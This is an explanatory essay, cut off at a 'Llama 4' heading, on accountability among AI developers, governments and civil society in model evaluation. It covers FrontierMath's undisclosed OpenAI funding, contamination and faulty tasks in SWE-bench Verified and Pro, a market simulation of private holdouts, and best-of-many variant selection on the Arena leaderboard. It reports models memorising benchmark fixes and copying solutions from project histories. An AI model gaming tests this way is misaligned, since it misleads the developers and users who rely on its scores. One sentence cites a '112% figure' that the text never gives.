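# Accountability and Information Flows Among AI Developers, Governments and Civil Society in Repeated Evaluation

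## Who are the parties, and what does it mean for one to be accountable to another?

AI evaluation is the testing of AI models to find out what they can do, how they tend to behave and what harm they might cause. Developers, the companies and groups that train and release the models, test their own systems. Government bodies and outside organisations test them too. Each new model goes through tests much like the last one's, often run by the same people. The results affect which model customers buy, where investors put their money and what regulators worry about.

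Much of the testing concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which laws identify by computing power or other thresholds. The parties are developers, governments and civil society. Civil society loosely covers the non-profit evaluators, academics, campaign groups, journalists and users' organisations that check on governments and AI companies from outside. A good deal of the trouble with AI testing arises because the people who know most about a model seldom have the power to act on what they know.

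### What each group knows, wants and can do

Developers know the most about their models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review for policymakers, outsiders often don't know what data a model was trained on, what safety problems arose during development, or how it did on internal tests. The leading companies also have internal systems more capable than any the public can use. Developers have decent reasons to withhold some of this information, such as protecting trade secrets and keeping models secure. But secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed data, and outsiders usually can't tell why a developer is withholding something.

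As businesses, developers want to sell their models and release them before their rivals do. Extra weeks of testing can reduce a developer's market share, while much of the harm from a bad model falls on people who never bought it. Developers also decide when to release a model, which outsiders may test it beforehand, and whether those testers see only its answers or its inner workings too. Although developers know the most about their models, they cannot always predict how a model will behave after training, and tests before release often fail to predict what happens in use.

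Governments can compel developers to act. A legislature can require them to test models, hand over documents or report accidents, and a regulator can fine those who refuse. But regulators get most of their information second-hand. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) maps the actors around AI testing and then simulates them. Its simulated regulators rely on public leaderboards, technical reports, audits, incident reports and press coverage, and cannot directly observe what a model can do or whether its users are satisfied. Some governments have started testing frontier models themselves. Many governments also have competing aims, since they want both to protect the public and to have a strong AI industry at home.

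Civil society has expertise, contact with the people whom AI systems affect, and the freedom to publish, but it lacks developers' files and governments' power. Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova (2024), in *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, interviewed 19 people from law, regulation and civil society organisations and had them read documents that companies had published about their models. The interviewees wanted to know, for example, who had framed the problem a model was supposed to solve, which metrics decided staff promotions, and how much the data labellers earned. Some compared their own influence to a fire alarm, by which they meant publicly shaming and pressuring a company until it changes course. Sixteen of the 19 were in the United States, and some people refused to take part because a technology company was paying for the research, so the harshest critics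 may be missing.

Civil society includes independent evaluators, a term that covers any organisation that tests a model it did not build, whether or not the developer pays it or grants it access. An independent evaluator can therefore have a conflict of interest, which exists when it stands to gain or lose something that could bias its judgement, for example when the company whose model it tests is also its customer. An evaluator with a conflict of interest may still be honest, but readers can't easily tell whether it is.

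Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, therefore require more than separate ownership. Under their definition, evaluators must be free to choose methods and to interpret and report results without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and access. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to continue this work over time. In the twelve African evaluation projects that Adan and colleagues studied, groups that designed the tests without controlling the resources behind them were at most partially independent.

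### An actor, a forum and consequences

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a single journalist. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Writers on AI have since adopted this definition, which is narrower than ordinary political usage, where "accountability" can mean almost anything good about an institution.

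Scholars disagree about whether that last condition is necessary, and some hold that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens sided with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, because without it the actor is only providing information. He defined sanctions fairly broadly, however, to include ruinous publicity as well as fines. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. For example, an ombudsman with no power to punish can expose a failing and leave parliament to impose a penalty.

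A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, results and safeguards. A developer that publishes one voluntarily has informed people, and may even have explained itself, but that alone does not make it accountable. It was free to leave out whatever it liked, it addressed the public rather than a body that can question it, and it need not face any consequences if a reader finds a gap. Bovens made the same point about open government, which he considered only a precondition for accountability. The card becomes part of an accountability relationship if, for example, a regulator can demand the test logs behind it and fine the company for a false statement. A newspaper could hold the company accountable in a weaker way, provided the company felt bound to answer its questions and feared the story.

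Consultation alone does not make a company accountable either. A company that invites campaigners to comment on a draft safety policy gets their views before it acts, but inviting comments does not make it answerable to them for what it does afterwards.

Bovens was writing about public bodies in the European Union, so his account needs some adjustment for private AI companies. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, keeps his actor and forum but explicitly adds the standards by which the forum judges. Such standards are scarce. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments that closed in March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". Without agreed standards, a forum can ask good questions but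 may struggle to judge whether the answers are adequate.

An organisation can also hold others accountable while being accountable itself. A government institute that questions developers must answer to ministers, and ministers to parliament. An evaluator answers to its peers for its methods. Bovens described the problem of "many eyes", where an organisation faces several forums that each judge it differently, and the problem of "many hands", where outsiders cannot work out who inside an organisation made a decision. AI companies plausibly have both problems. A regulator, a hospital and a reporter will read the same test result for different purposes, and a decision to release may pass through research, legal and product teams before anyone signs it.

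The *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024), from the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes much the same idea as a chain. Information about an AI system supports independent evaluation, and both lead to consequences: liability in court, regulation, or the choices of buyers. NTIA published the report after receiving more than 1,400 public comments. The chapter on *Information Flow* (2024) distinguishes "push", when developers publish information, from "pull", when outsiders get access and look for themselves, and recommends a mix. The overview, *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024), states plainly that disclosure alone makes nobody accountable. The report is now a historical document, since it relied on a presidential order of October 2023 and the American policy of requiring reports from developers ended in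 2025.

Describing accountability as a chain misses how the penalties at the end can affect what developers disclose at the start. One person Kawakami and colleagues interviewed said that company lawyers worry about liability if the company admits to knowing of a harm. Another expected companies to publish documents that made them look good and withhold problematic ones. If they are right, penalties for harm can make developers less open, and a duty to disclose needs a separate penalty for withholding information.

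### One model through the cycle

Suppose a company is developing a model called Heron. Long before Heron exists, a university group writes 1,000 questions on computer security. Together with a scoring rule, the questions form a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. The group publishes 200 questions as examples and keeps the other 800 from developers as a private holdout. This guards against contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model can score well by recall. NIST (2026) launched a testing programme on this principle, in which developers volunteer their models and the test data stays sealed off. At this stage, the people who know the most are the question writers and anyone they have shown the questions to.

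Heron's developer then tests the model for months and sees every run. A few weeks before launch, it gives a government institute and an independent evaluator access to the model for what is called pre-deployment testing. These outside testers learn what their own tests show, within the time and access they get. They can mostly just advise the developer, which can still retrain the model or delay its launch.

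Suppose Heron took the security benchmark five times under different settings, and its system card gives only the best score. The card contains nothing false, but this is selective disclosure, which means publishing the favourable results and leaving out the rest. Dave and colleagues treat something like it as normal behaviour, since in their simulation a model's published score can go up but never down. Customers and investors act on the published score. A regulator may be able to ask for the other four, if the law allows.

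The developer decides whether to release a model. It weighs the evaluation results against a rival's launch date and may also compare them with safety thresholds it set for itself. A government can intervene only where a law gives it the power. An evaluator can object publicly if its agreement with the developer permits that.

Once Heron is on sale, its use produces new evidence. The developer has usage records. The hospitals and firms that deploy the model know what it does in their own setting, which the developer may not. NTIA noted that developers and deployers each lack information the other has. Someone may also file an incident report, which notifies an authority, an affected party or the public that an AI system caused harm or nearly did. This evidence matters even when a model scores well on tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a medical study of more than 300,000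 real interactions in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers.

A year later, every leading model scores above 95% on the security benchmark, so evaluators can no longer use it to distinguish between them. Some of the improvement is real progress, but some may be due to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once it becomes a target. The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. Its popular wording comes from Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), on audits of British universities.

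Goodhart's law can operate without any cheating. Suppose a model has two skills, coding and clear communication. The benchmark score weights them at 0.8 and 0.2, while users' satisfaction weights them at 0.4 and 0.6. If a developer has enough money to raise one skill by 10 points, improving coding adds 8 points to the score and 4 to satisfaction, while improving communication adds 2 to the score and 6 to satisfaction. A developer guided by the leaderboard will choose coding. The simulation by Dave and colleagues uses the same arithmetic with six skills, and its developers have to learn the hidden weights from their own scores. In that simulation, switching to private holdouts narrowed the gap between scores and satisfaction on most benchmarks and widened it on a few. The gap is partly built into the simulation's rules, so the result is evidence that the mechanism is coherent, but little evidence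 of how large the effect is in the real market.

Someone now has to revise the benchmark or retire it. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) assigns much of this responsibility to the benchmark's makers, who know its faults best. It recommends that they number their versions and plan for retirement from the start, and that government bodies and industry groups help with enforcement. AI developers also have an incentive to influence how benchmarks are designed, and according to the economic model in *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), that incentive grows as more depends on the scores.

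| Step | Who holds the information | Who receives it | Who can act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark built | Question writers | Everyone, for the published questions | Question writers |
| Model tested | Developer; outside testers for their own runs | Outside testers, as far as the developer allows | Developer |
| Results published | Developer | Customers, investors, regulators, journalists | Customers and investors; regulators where the law lets them ask for more |
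| Release decided | Developer | The public, usually afterwards | Developer; governments with a legal power to intervene |
| Use monitored | Developer (usage records); deployers and users (harm) | Authorities and the public, through incident reports | Developer, regulators, courts |
| Benchmark revised | Benchmark makers; developers, who know how they trained for it | Everyone, for the published changes | Benchmark makers |

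When the company trains Heron 2, the same people meet again. The institute asks for access, the university group brings new questions, and the journalist who found out about the four missing scores reads the new system card more skeptically. The arrangement is a repeated one because everybody remembers the last round and expects another. Adan and colleagues, following the researcher Meredith Whittaker, describe how people who depend on industry's resources feel pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access, even when nobody censors them. The last round affects the developer too. If it misled the institute about Heron, it will have to explain itself before anyone there takes its word on Heron 2.

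## Who builds the benchmarks, and who sees the questions first?

The university group that wrote Heron's security questions needed money, time and experts. To build a benchmark, someone first decides which ability or danger to measure and what kind of task would reveal it. Specialists write the tasks and reference answers, other specialists check them, and programmers write the software that runs a model on the tasks and scores the results. The makers have to keep correcting mistakes and adding harder tasks for as long as people use the benchmark. A university, a charity, a government or a company whose own models will be tested on it may pay for this work.

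A company that funds a benchmark can find out what the benchmark will measure before its rivals do. Depending on the contract, it may also get the questions and worked solutions. It could train a model on them, which is the plainest form of contamination. It could also run every experimental version of a model on the questions and keep the changes that raise the score. This is harder to detect, and it fits the model to the test even though the answers were never in its training data. A rival that has to send a finished model to the benchmark's makers gets back one score and can do much less with it.

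### FrontierMath and its funder

Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, built FrontierMath to test models on mathematics that takes specialists hours or days. The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders and reached an agreement with OpenAI. Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives the terms. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It has the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it gets only the questions. Epoch may test any company's models on FrontierMath and publish the results, but it cannot share the material with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to tell the public who was paying.

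Epoch asked for that permission before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but did not get it in time. More than 60 mathematicians had created the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, and the announcement did not mention OpenAI. On 20 December OpenAI presented a new model, o3, which scored about 25% on FrontierMath, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch had received permission just before the presentation and added an acknowledgement to its paper the same day, but it still did not disclose that OpenAI had the questions and answers.

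That became public in January 2025, after a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, described how little the contributing mathematicians knew. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email the problems or put them in shared online editors, to prevent leaks. The post's author believed that most contributors expected the questions to stay private, but OpenAI already had access to problems they were trying not to leak.

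An Epoch representative replied in the thread that this had been a mistake. Epoch had told some contributors, but not all, that an AI lab was paying, and it had not named the lab. The representative blamed the contract, which had "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing the funder and its access to the data. But Epoch later admitted in a clarification that nothing in the agreement had stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring their work.

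OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train on the problems. Commenters in the thread pointed out that nobody outside could check this, and that the agreement did not obviously cover using the scores to steer development. An OpenAI researcher publicly denied that the company had used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 or its predecessor, o1. Epoch's lead mathematician thought o3's score was genuine but, as The Decoder reported, could not vouch for it until Epoch had run its own test on the holdout set. That set, which Epoch had offered as a safeguard in its first reply, was still unfinished.

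Epoch AI has since published exactly what OpenAI can see, and has compared scores on the open and held-back problems. Its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Tiers 1–3 are the original problems, and Tier 4 is a harder set added later.

| | Private problems | Open to OpenAI in full | Held back from OpenAI | Score on open problems | Score on held-back problems |
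|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 237 | 53 (solutions only) | 52% | 42% |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 20 (questions and solutions) | 25% | 55% |

If OpenAI's access had inflated its scores, the model should have done better on the problems OpenAI has. It scored 10 points higher on those problems in Tiers 1–3 but much lower on them in Tier 4, and Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.2 Pro, solved 18% of the open Tier 4 problems and 50% of the held-back ones, which Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* described as "no evidence of over-fitting".

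These comparisons make gross cheating unlikely, but they can't rule out a modest advantage. Tiers 1–3 have only 53 held-back problems, so a gap has to reach about 15 points to be statistically significant by the usual tests. OpenAI also has the questions for those 53, and a company with enough money could hire mathematicians to solve them. The comparisons also don't show what o3 would have scored in an independent test in 2024. Epoch took no part in OpenAI's own o3 runs, which may have used a smaller set of 180 problems and more computing power, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

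The late disclosure did harm even if no score was inflated. For more than two months, people reading about FrontierMath could not take OpenAI's access into account, and any mathematician who would have refused to work for OpenAI had no chance to refuse.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and access before they took part, and it now states OpenAI's role on its FrontierMath pages. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, paid for a test of its Grok 4 model, Epoch reported the payment, signed no confidentiality agreement and kept the right to publish the results however they turned out. Epoch also publicly lists its larger donors. One of them, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, gave $70,000 in March 2025 to improve FrontierMath.

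Epoch AI's later benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, largely avoids the problem of who holds the answers, because nobody has them. It introduced 14 problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, each with a program that can check a proposed solution. The charity Schmidt Sciences supported the work. Epoch sells access to the checking programs to help pay for new problems, and has committed to offering it on uniform terms and never exclusively. A buyer whose model solves a problem must notify Epoch and the mathematician who contributed it. The design works only for problems whose solutions a computer can check, and Epoch has to remove each problem once someone solves it. Selling access also leaves Epoch partly dependent on fees from the companies it tests, although no single company gets a head start.

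Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After checking by hand, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the benchmark, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Thousands of mathematicians could have quickly spotted some of these errors, but hardly any of them had access to the questions. The scores in the table come from the uncorrected version.

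### How SWE-bench Verified wore out

Public questions are easier to check but also much easier for models to memorise. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from GitHub, the site where programmers share code. A model receives a real bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. Many of the original tasks were vague or had faulty tests, so OpenAI paid software engineers to review 1,699 of them, with three engineers on each, and kept 500, which it released in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). Scores on the new version became standard in model announcements, and OpenAI also used them to help judge whether its own models were becoming dangerously autonomous.

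Progress then slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test were to blame. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In one task, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another, the original programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests checked all three although the task described only one.

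The audit deliberately looked at tasks models found hard, so its 59.4% failure rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks is about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every task except those would score about 84%, not far above where the scores had stalled.

Some models solved faulty tasks anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. One required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django, the web software concerned, had added this setting in about version 4.1. The model had evidently learned this from public material about the later code.

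OpenAI then checked for contamination more widely. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns, while another model judged how much specific detail they recalled. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the task description in at least some cases. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so OpenAI also had to check that the model's questions had not given them away. The exercise showed that memorisation had happened in all three companies' models, but not how many points of any model's score came from it.

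Outsiders could have found much of this, since the tasks and tests were public and anyone could pay to query the models. But OpenAI had thousands of its own test runs to search, could pay six engineers to read one task, and could read GPT-5.2's reasoning, which customers normally see only in summary. It could also choose when to look. It audited the benchmark after scores had levelled off, and nobody could have made it do so while they were still rising and bringing good publicity. OpenAI did name some of the faulty tasks, so others can read them and check its findings.

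OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, asked other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark from the data company Scale AI. It withdrew that recommendation less than five months later, on 8 July 2026, as The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reported. Scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken. OpenAI's AI-assisted review counted 200 broken tasks, and human engineers counted 249. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reported that Artificial Analysis had found some models copying solutions from the projects' histories.

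OpenAI blamed much of the trouble on where the tasks came from. Programmers write bug reports and tests for colleagues who already know the project, and these often work poorly as benchmark tasks. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write tasks for testing models. In February it had also called for more privately written benchmarks. That would reduce memorisation, but a few people would again hold the questions, as with FrontierMath.

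### Would keeping the questions private make scores more honest?

The simulation by Dave and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to work out how private holdouts would affect a whole market. It has six developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a news outlet, four kinds of funder and 51 groups of customers, and it runs for 40 rounds, each representing a month. In one version, language models play the developers, funders and regulator, and write out their reasoning. In the other, everyone follows fixed rules. The customers and news outlet follow fixed rules in both.

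Every actor can see public information, including published scores, rankings and market shares. Each actor's plans and beliefs are private. No one can see what each model can really do, how satisfied customers really are, or the skill weights that developers have to infer from their scores.

For each benchmark, Dave and colleagues measure a score–satisfaction gap, which is a model's published score minus its users' satisfaction. They give most weight to users whose needs resemble what the benchmark tests. A positive gap means the score overstates user satisfaction. The researchers compared five arrangements, ranging from all questions public to all questions private, with 50 rule-based runs and 10 language-model runs of each. In the language-model runs, making every benchmark private narrowed the gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks. It widened the gap on Instruction Following, Clinical Reasoning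 and Legal Reasoning in all ten runs. The rule-based runs showed the same direction of change on 12 of the 13 benchmarks.

The Clinical Reasoning benchmark shows how keeping questions private can backfire. Its largest weight, 0.65, is on knowledge, but its private questions do not match the public ones exactly and shift some of the credit from knowledge to reasoning. Across all 13 benchmarks, reasoning gets about 0.26 of the weight and knowledge only about 0.16, so developers who follow the scores build models that are stronger in reasoning than in knowledge.

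Suppose a model scores 50 for knowledge and 80 for reasoning, and the public questions weight these at 0.65 and 0.35. Its overall score is 60.5. If the private questions weight them equally, its score rises to 65. If satisfaction among the doctors who use it is 58, the gap between score and satisfaction grows from 2.5 points to 7, even though neither the model nor the doctors have changed.

Most of the effect therefore comes from what the private questions test, and very little from secrecy itself. In a control condition, Dave and colleagues kept results private but did not change the weights, and each benchmark's gap widened in only 40 to 70% of runs, about what chance would produce. Scoring the finished models from the rule-based runs under both sets of weights accounted for 93 to 96% of the change. Developers had hardly changed what they did in response to the private questions. The practical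 lesson for benchmark builders is to check that the private questions measure the same mix of skills as the public ones.

The simulation cannot show whether any real benchmark has this fault. Dave and colleagues present their results as hypotheses, which no one can test in a real market because true ability and satisfaction cannot be observed there. They set the skill weights by hand, and a single adjustment to them represents memorised answers, training aimed at the test and deliberately different questions. The results also depend on which benchmarks exist and whose satisfaction counts. When the opening set included a benchmark of specialist knowledge, Clinical and Legal Reasoning never widened in the rule-based runs. When only customers with a strong interest in safety counted, four of the 13 verdicts flipped. The simulated market also leaves out new entrants, developers' internal safety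 tests and buyers who run their own trials.

In a smaller experiment, Dave and colleagues gave the evaluator a conflict of interest by making it a business that charges developers for extra attempts at its leaderboard and gives paying developers early information about new benchmarks. They ran this only twice with language models and 30 times with fixed rules. In both language-model runs, the average gap grew by about one point on a 100-point scale. One developer gained 7 points of market share in one run and 9 in the other, while putting slightly less of its budget into safety. Market concentration rose in the rule-based runs and fell in the language-model runs, but neither change was large enough to be conclusive. The experiment makes it plausible that this conflict of interest widens the gap, but shows very little else. Dave and colleagues mention FrontierMath as a real case where a sponsor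 may learn about a benchmark before its competitors, but they have only sketched how to simulate sponsorship.

### Who should write which tests

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues compare four arrangements. A government institute can write a test itself, write it with hired experts, leave the work to outside groups that receive grants from public bodies or AI companies, or leave it to the AI companies themselves.

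The case for having companies build the benchmarks rests mainly on their expertise and access. Their staff know how to get the best performance out of a model, and some tests of dangerous abilities require repeated work on the particular model, sometimes including its inner workings. Companies can also do this fairly cheaply. But a company that writes its own test has an obvious interest in passing it, especially if regulators will use the result. Thurnherr and colleagues would more readily accept company-built tests where a public body could find out that a test was bad, and they ask how long that would take.

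OpenAI's experts reviewed every task in SWE-bench Verified and still let at least 80 or so faulty ones through, so their expertise did not guarantee a good test. But because the tasks were public, anyone could confirm the faults once somebody had pointed them out. Outsiders can't do the same with a company's private test unless they have the right to inspect it.

Outside evaluators are further from the product, and several of them can test for the same danger in different ways or repeat one another's work. But taking developers' money creates a conflict of interest, and FrontierMath's funding terms show how much an evaluator may concede before any testing starts. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that government institutes negotiate access to models on evaluators' behalf, which would make evaluators less dependent on contracts with developers and let officials see the contracts' terms. They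 also recommend public grants and official accreditation. Several people who wrote the memo work for outside evaluators or government institutes, which would gain work or influence from these proposals. The proposals may still be good, but developers would probably have made different ones.

Governments have the strongest claim to write a test when it depends on secrets. Question writers may need classified knowledge of existing pathogens to test whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, and Thurnherr and colleagues would have governments write such tests in-house. They also warn against exaggerating the need for clearances. A test of whether a model helps novices understand published biology can compare people who have the model with people who don't, and needs no classified material. For tests like this, they recommend paying several outside groups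 to build them, and perhaps also requiring companies to build tests that others can verify. They recommend much the same for many tests of cyberattack skills.

Government tests are expensive, public bodies can be slow to build skills in a new field, and a classified test is even harder for outsiders to correct than FrontierMath was. A country that relied on one institute for all its tests could be left without any if the institute lost its budget. Thurnherr and colleagues therefore want governments to spend the next few years helping a varied market of evaluators to grow, and then mostly to oversee it. They do not show that such a market would pay for itself. If developers are the only large customers, the market will have the same conflict of interest that public money was supposed to remove.

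### Harms that nobody pays to measure

Each of these parties has reasons to build some tests and neglect others. Developers pay for hard tests of mathematics and coding partly because good scores help to sell models. Dave and colleagues simulated benchmarks modelled on those available in 2023. These benchmarks gave reasoning and coding more weight than customers did, and gave too little weight to communication early in a run and to safety later. Governments have an obvious interest in testing for risks from weapons and cyberattacks.

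That leaves harms that build up slowly or fall on people who aren't customers. People may come to trust AI advice too much, workers may lose their jobs, and data centres may damage the places around them. Dave and colleagues list such harms among their simulation's omissions. Some would be difficult to benchmark at all. A decent test of over-reliance needs human participants, probably over weeks, and new participants for each important model. A developer that paid for such a test would produce evidence against its own product, while its competitors would have none against theirs. Users' organisations would like the results but can rarely afford the study.

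Academics do build some such tests, because a good new benchmark can make a career. One of the first four benchmarks in the simulation is based on TruthfulQA, a real test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. But an academic gets much less credit for running the same test on the twentieth model, or for fixing faulty questions five years later, so funding is probably shortest for upkeep.

Thurnherr and colleagues propose that public bodies list the tests they expect to exist and require companies to report the ones they have built or run, so that officials can see what is missing. They add that a government too sure of its list could discourage evaluators from looking for dangers that aren't on it.

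## How do repeated submissions to a leaderboard distort the scores?

The people who run a leaderboard can avoid writing questions by letting the public ask them. Arena, which has also been called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, works this way. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. New questions arrive every day, so a developer can't simply train on a fixed list.

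Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. The method assigns each AI model a strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If A's strength is 3 and B's is 1, A should win 75% of the votes. The method can rank two models that voters have never compared directly if a chain of shared opponents connects them. The published score is a logarithm of the strength, on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes and a 20-point lead about 53%.

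Developers also get data from Arena. Many run their models on their own servers, so they receive every request that visitors send to those models, in effect getting market research for free.

### Meta's 27 variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited Arena using records of 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this. The audit grew out of a complaint in November 2024, when they asked Arena's organisers why visitors saw a Cohere model less often than the big companies' models. During those discussions, they learned that some developers were privately testing several unreleased versions at once.

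Singh and colleagues collected match-ups amounting to about 5,800 votes from the live site between January and March 2025, because Arena had removed the private tests from the datasets it released. They asked the anonymous models who had made them, and counted 27 private variants from Meta, all in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, 10 from Google and none from academic labs. The counts are approximate because models sometimes misname their makers. Meta's count may also be unusually high partly because it was preparing a launch during those three months.

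A developer could see the private scores of all its variants and then release only the highest-scoring one. This selective disclosure raises the published score even when the variants are equally good.

### The arithmetic of picking the best

Each score is based on a limited number of votes, so it contains some random error, with standard deviation *s*. A single score is as likely to be too high as too low, but the best of several scores is usually too high. If all the variants are equally good and their errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the expected overestimate in the best score depends only on *s* and the number of variants tried.

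| Tries | Expected excess of the best score | With *s* = 10 points | With 3,000 votes each (*s* ≈ 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56*s* | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.85*s* | 8.5 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.54*s* | 15 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.0*s* | 20 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25*s* | 22 | 14 |

The value of *s* depends mainly on the number of votes. For two evenly matched models, 1,000 votes leave a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points in the win rate. Each percentage point corresponds to about 7 points of score, so *s* is about 11. With 3,000 votes, it is about 6. So 27 tries at 1,000 votes each would add roughly 20 points even if the model did not improve.

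Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model to Arena without telling the organisers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The organisers objected in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was just statistical noise. They were right, but a developer that can publish the higher score and withdraw the lower one benefits from that noise.

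The two sides disagreed far more about the size of the effect. The paper reports that its simulation produced a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, but also a gain of about 50 points from 20. Both figures can't describe the same set-up. LMArena replied that the original simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had picked arbitrarily. Its own analysis put the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The rough calculation above gives 14, so LMArena's figure is believable. A 100-point gain from 10 variants would require their scores to have a spread of about 65 points, several times what random voting error produces.

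Real variants differ in quality, though, so part of the gain is real. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of *t*. The best of 27 will score about 2.0 × √(*s*² + *t*²) above the average variant, and the real share of that gain is *t*² / (*s*² + *t*²). If *s* and *t* are both 10, the winner scores about 28 points above average, of which 14 are real and 14 are luck. If *t* is 20 instead, the winner scores about 45 points above average, of which about 9 are luck.

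Singh and colleagues also submitted two versions of a larger Cohere model. These scored 1097 and 1059, a gap that chance alone would rarely produce. Without private tests on Arena, Cohere would have had to choose between them using its own, less relevant measurements. The Decoder reported that the organisers defended pre-release testing on these grounds, saying it was good if testing helped developers build models that millions of people prefer.

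I accept that defence only in part. The gain is real in that the chosen variant would win more votes in a new test, but the variant may not be any better at the work a hospital or a bank needs done. The gain also isn't evidence that one developer is better at building models than another if the first had 27 chances to find a popular variant and the second had one.

### What the extra data is worth

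Submitting more variants also gives a developer more of the public's prompts. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of Arena's data over the whole period and Google received 19.2%. By the same estimate, 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

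LMArena objected that open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard's activity. The paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%, so the disagreement is mostly about how to label open models. LMArena also said that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. That is sensible for a website, but it gives the leading companies more data to help them stay ahead.

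Training on past leaderboard questions can help a model answer new ones. About 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024 came up again word for word in January. To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with Arena data making up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training mix. They compared each version's answers with those of a small Meta model on 500 questions from ArenaHard, a fixed test drawn from Arena. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%. On MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the Arena data did not make the model better in general.

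An AI model, not human voters, judged the answers behind the 112% figure, and LMArena complained that the result was not evidence about the live leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that ArenaHard's rankings had a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a correlation among ordinary models may weaken for a model trained on this kind of question, which is another example of Goodhart's law. The experiment makes it likely that Arena data helps a model on Arena, but it can't show how many points OpenAI or Google gained, or whether they trained on the data at all.

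### Llama 4

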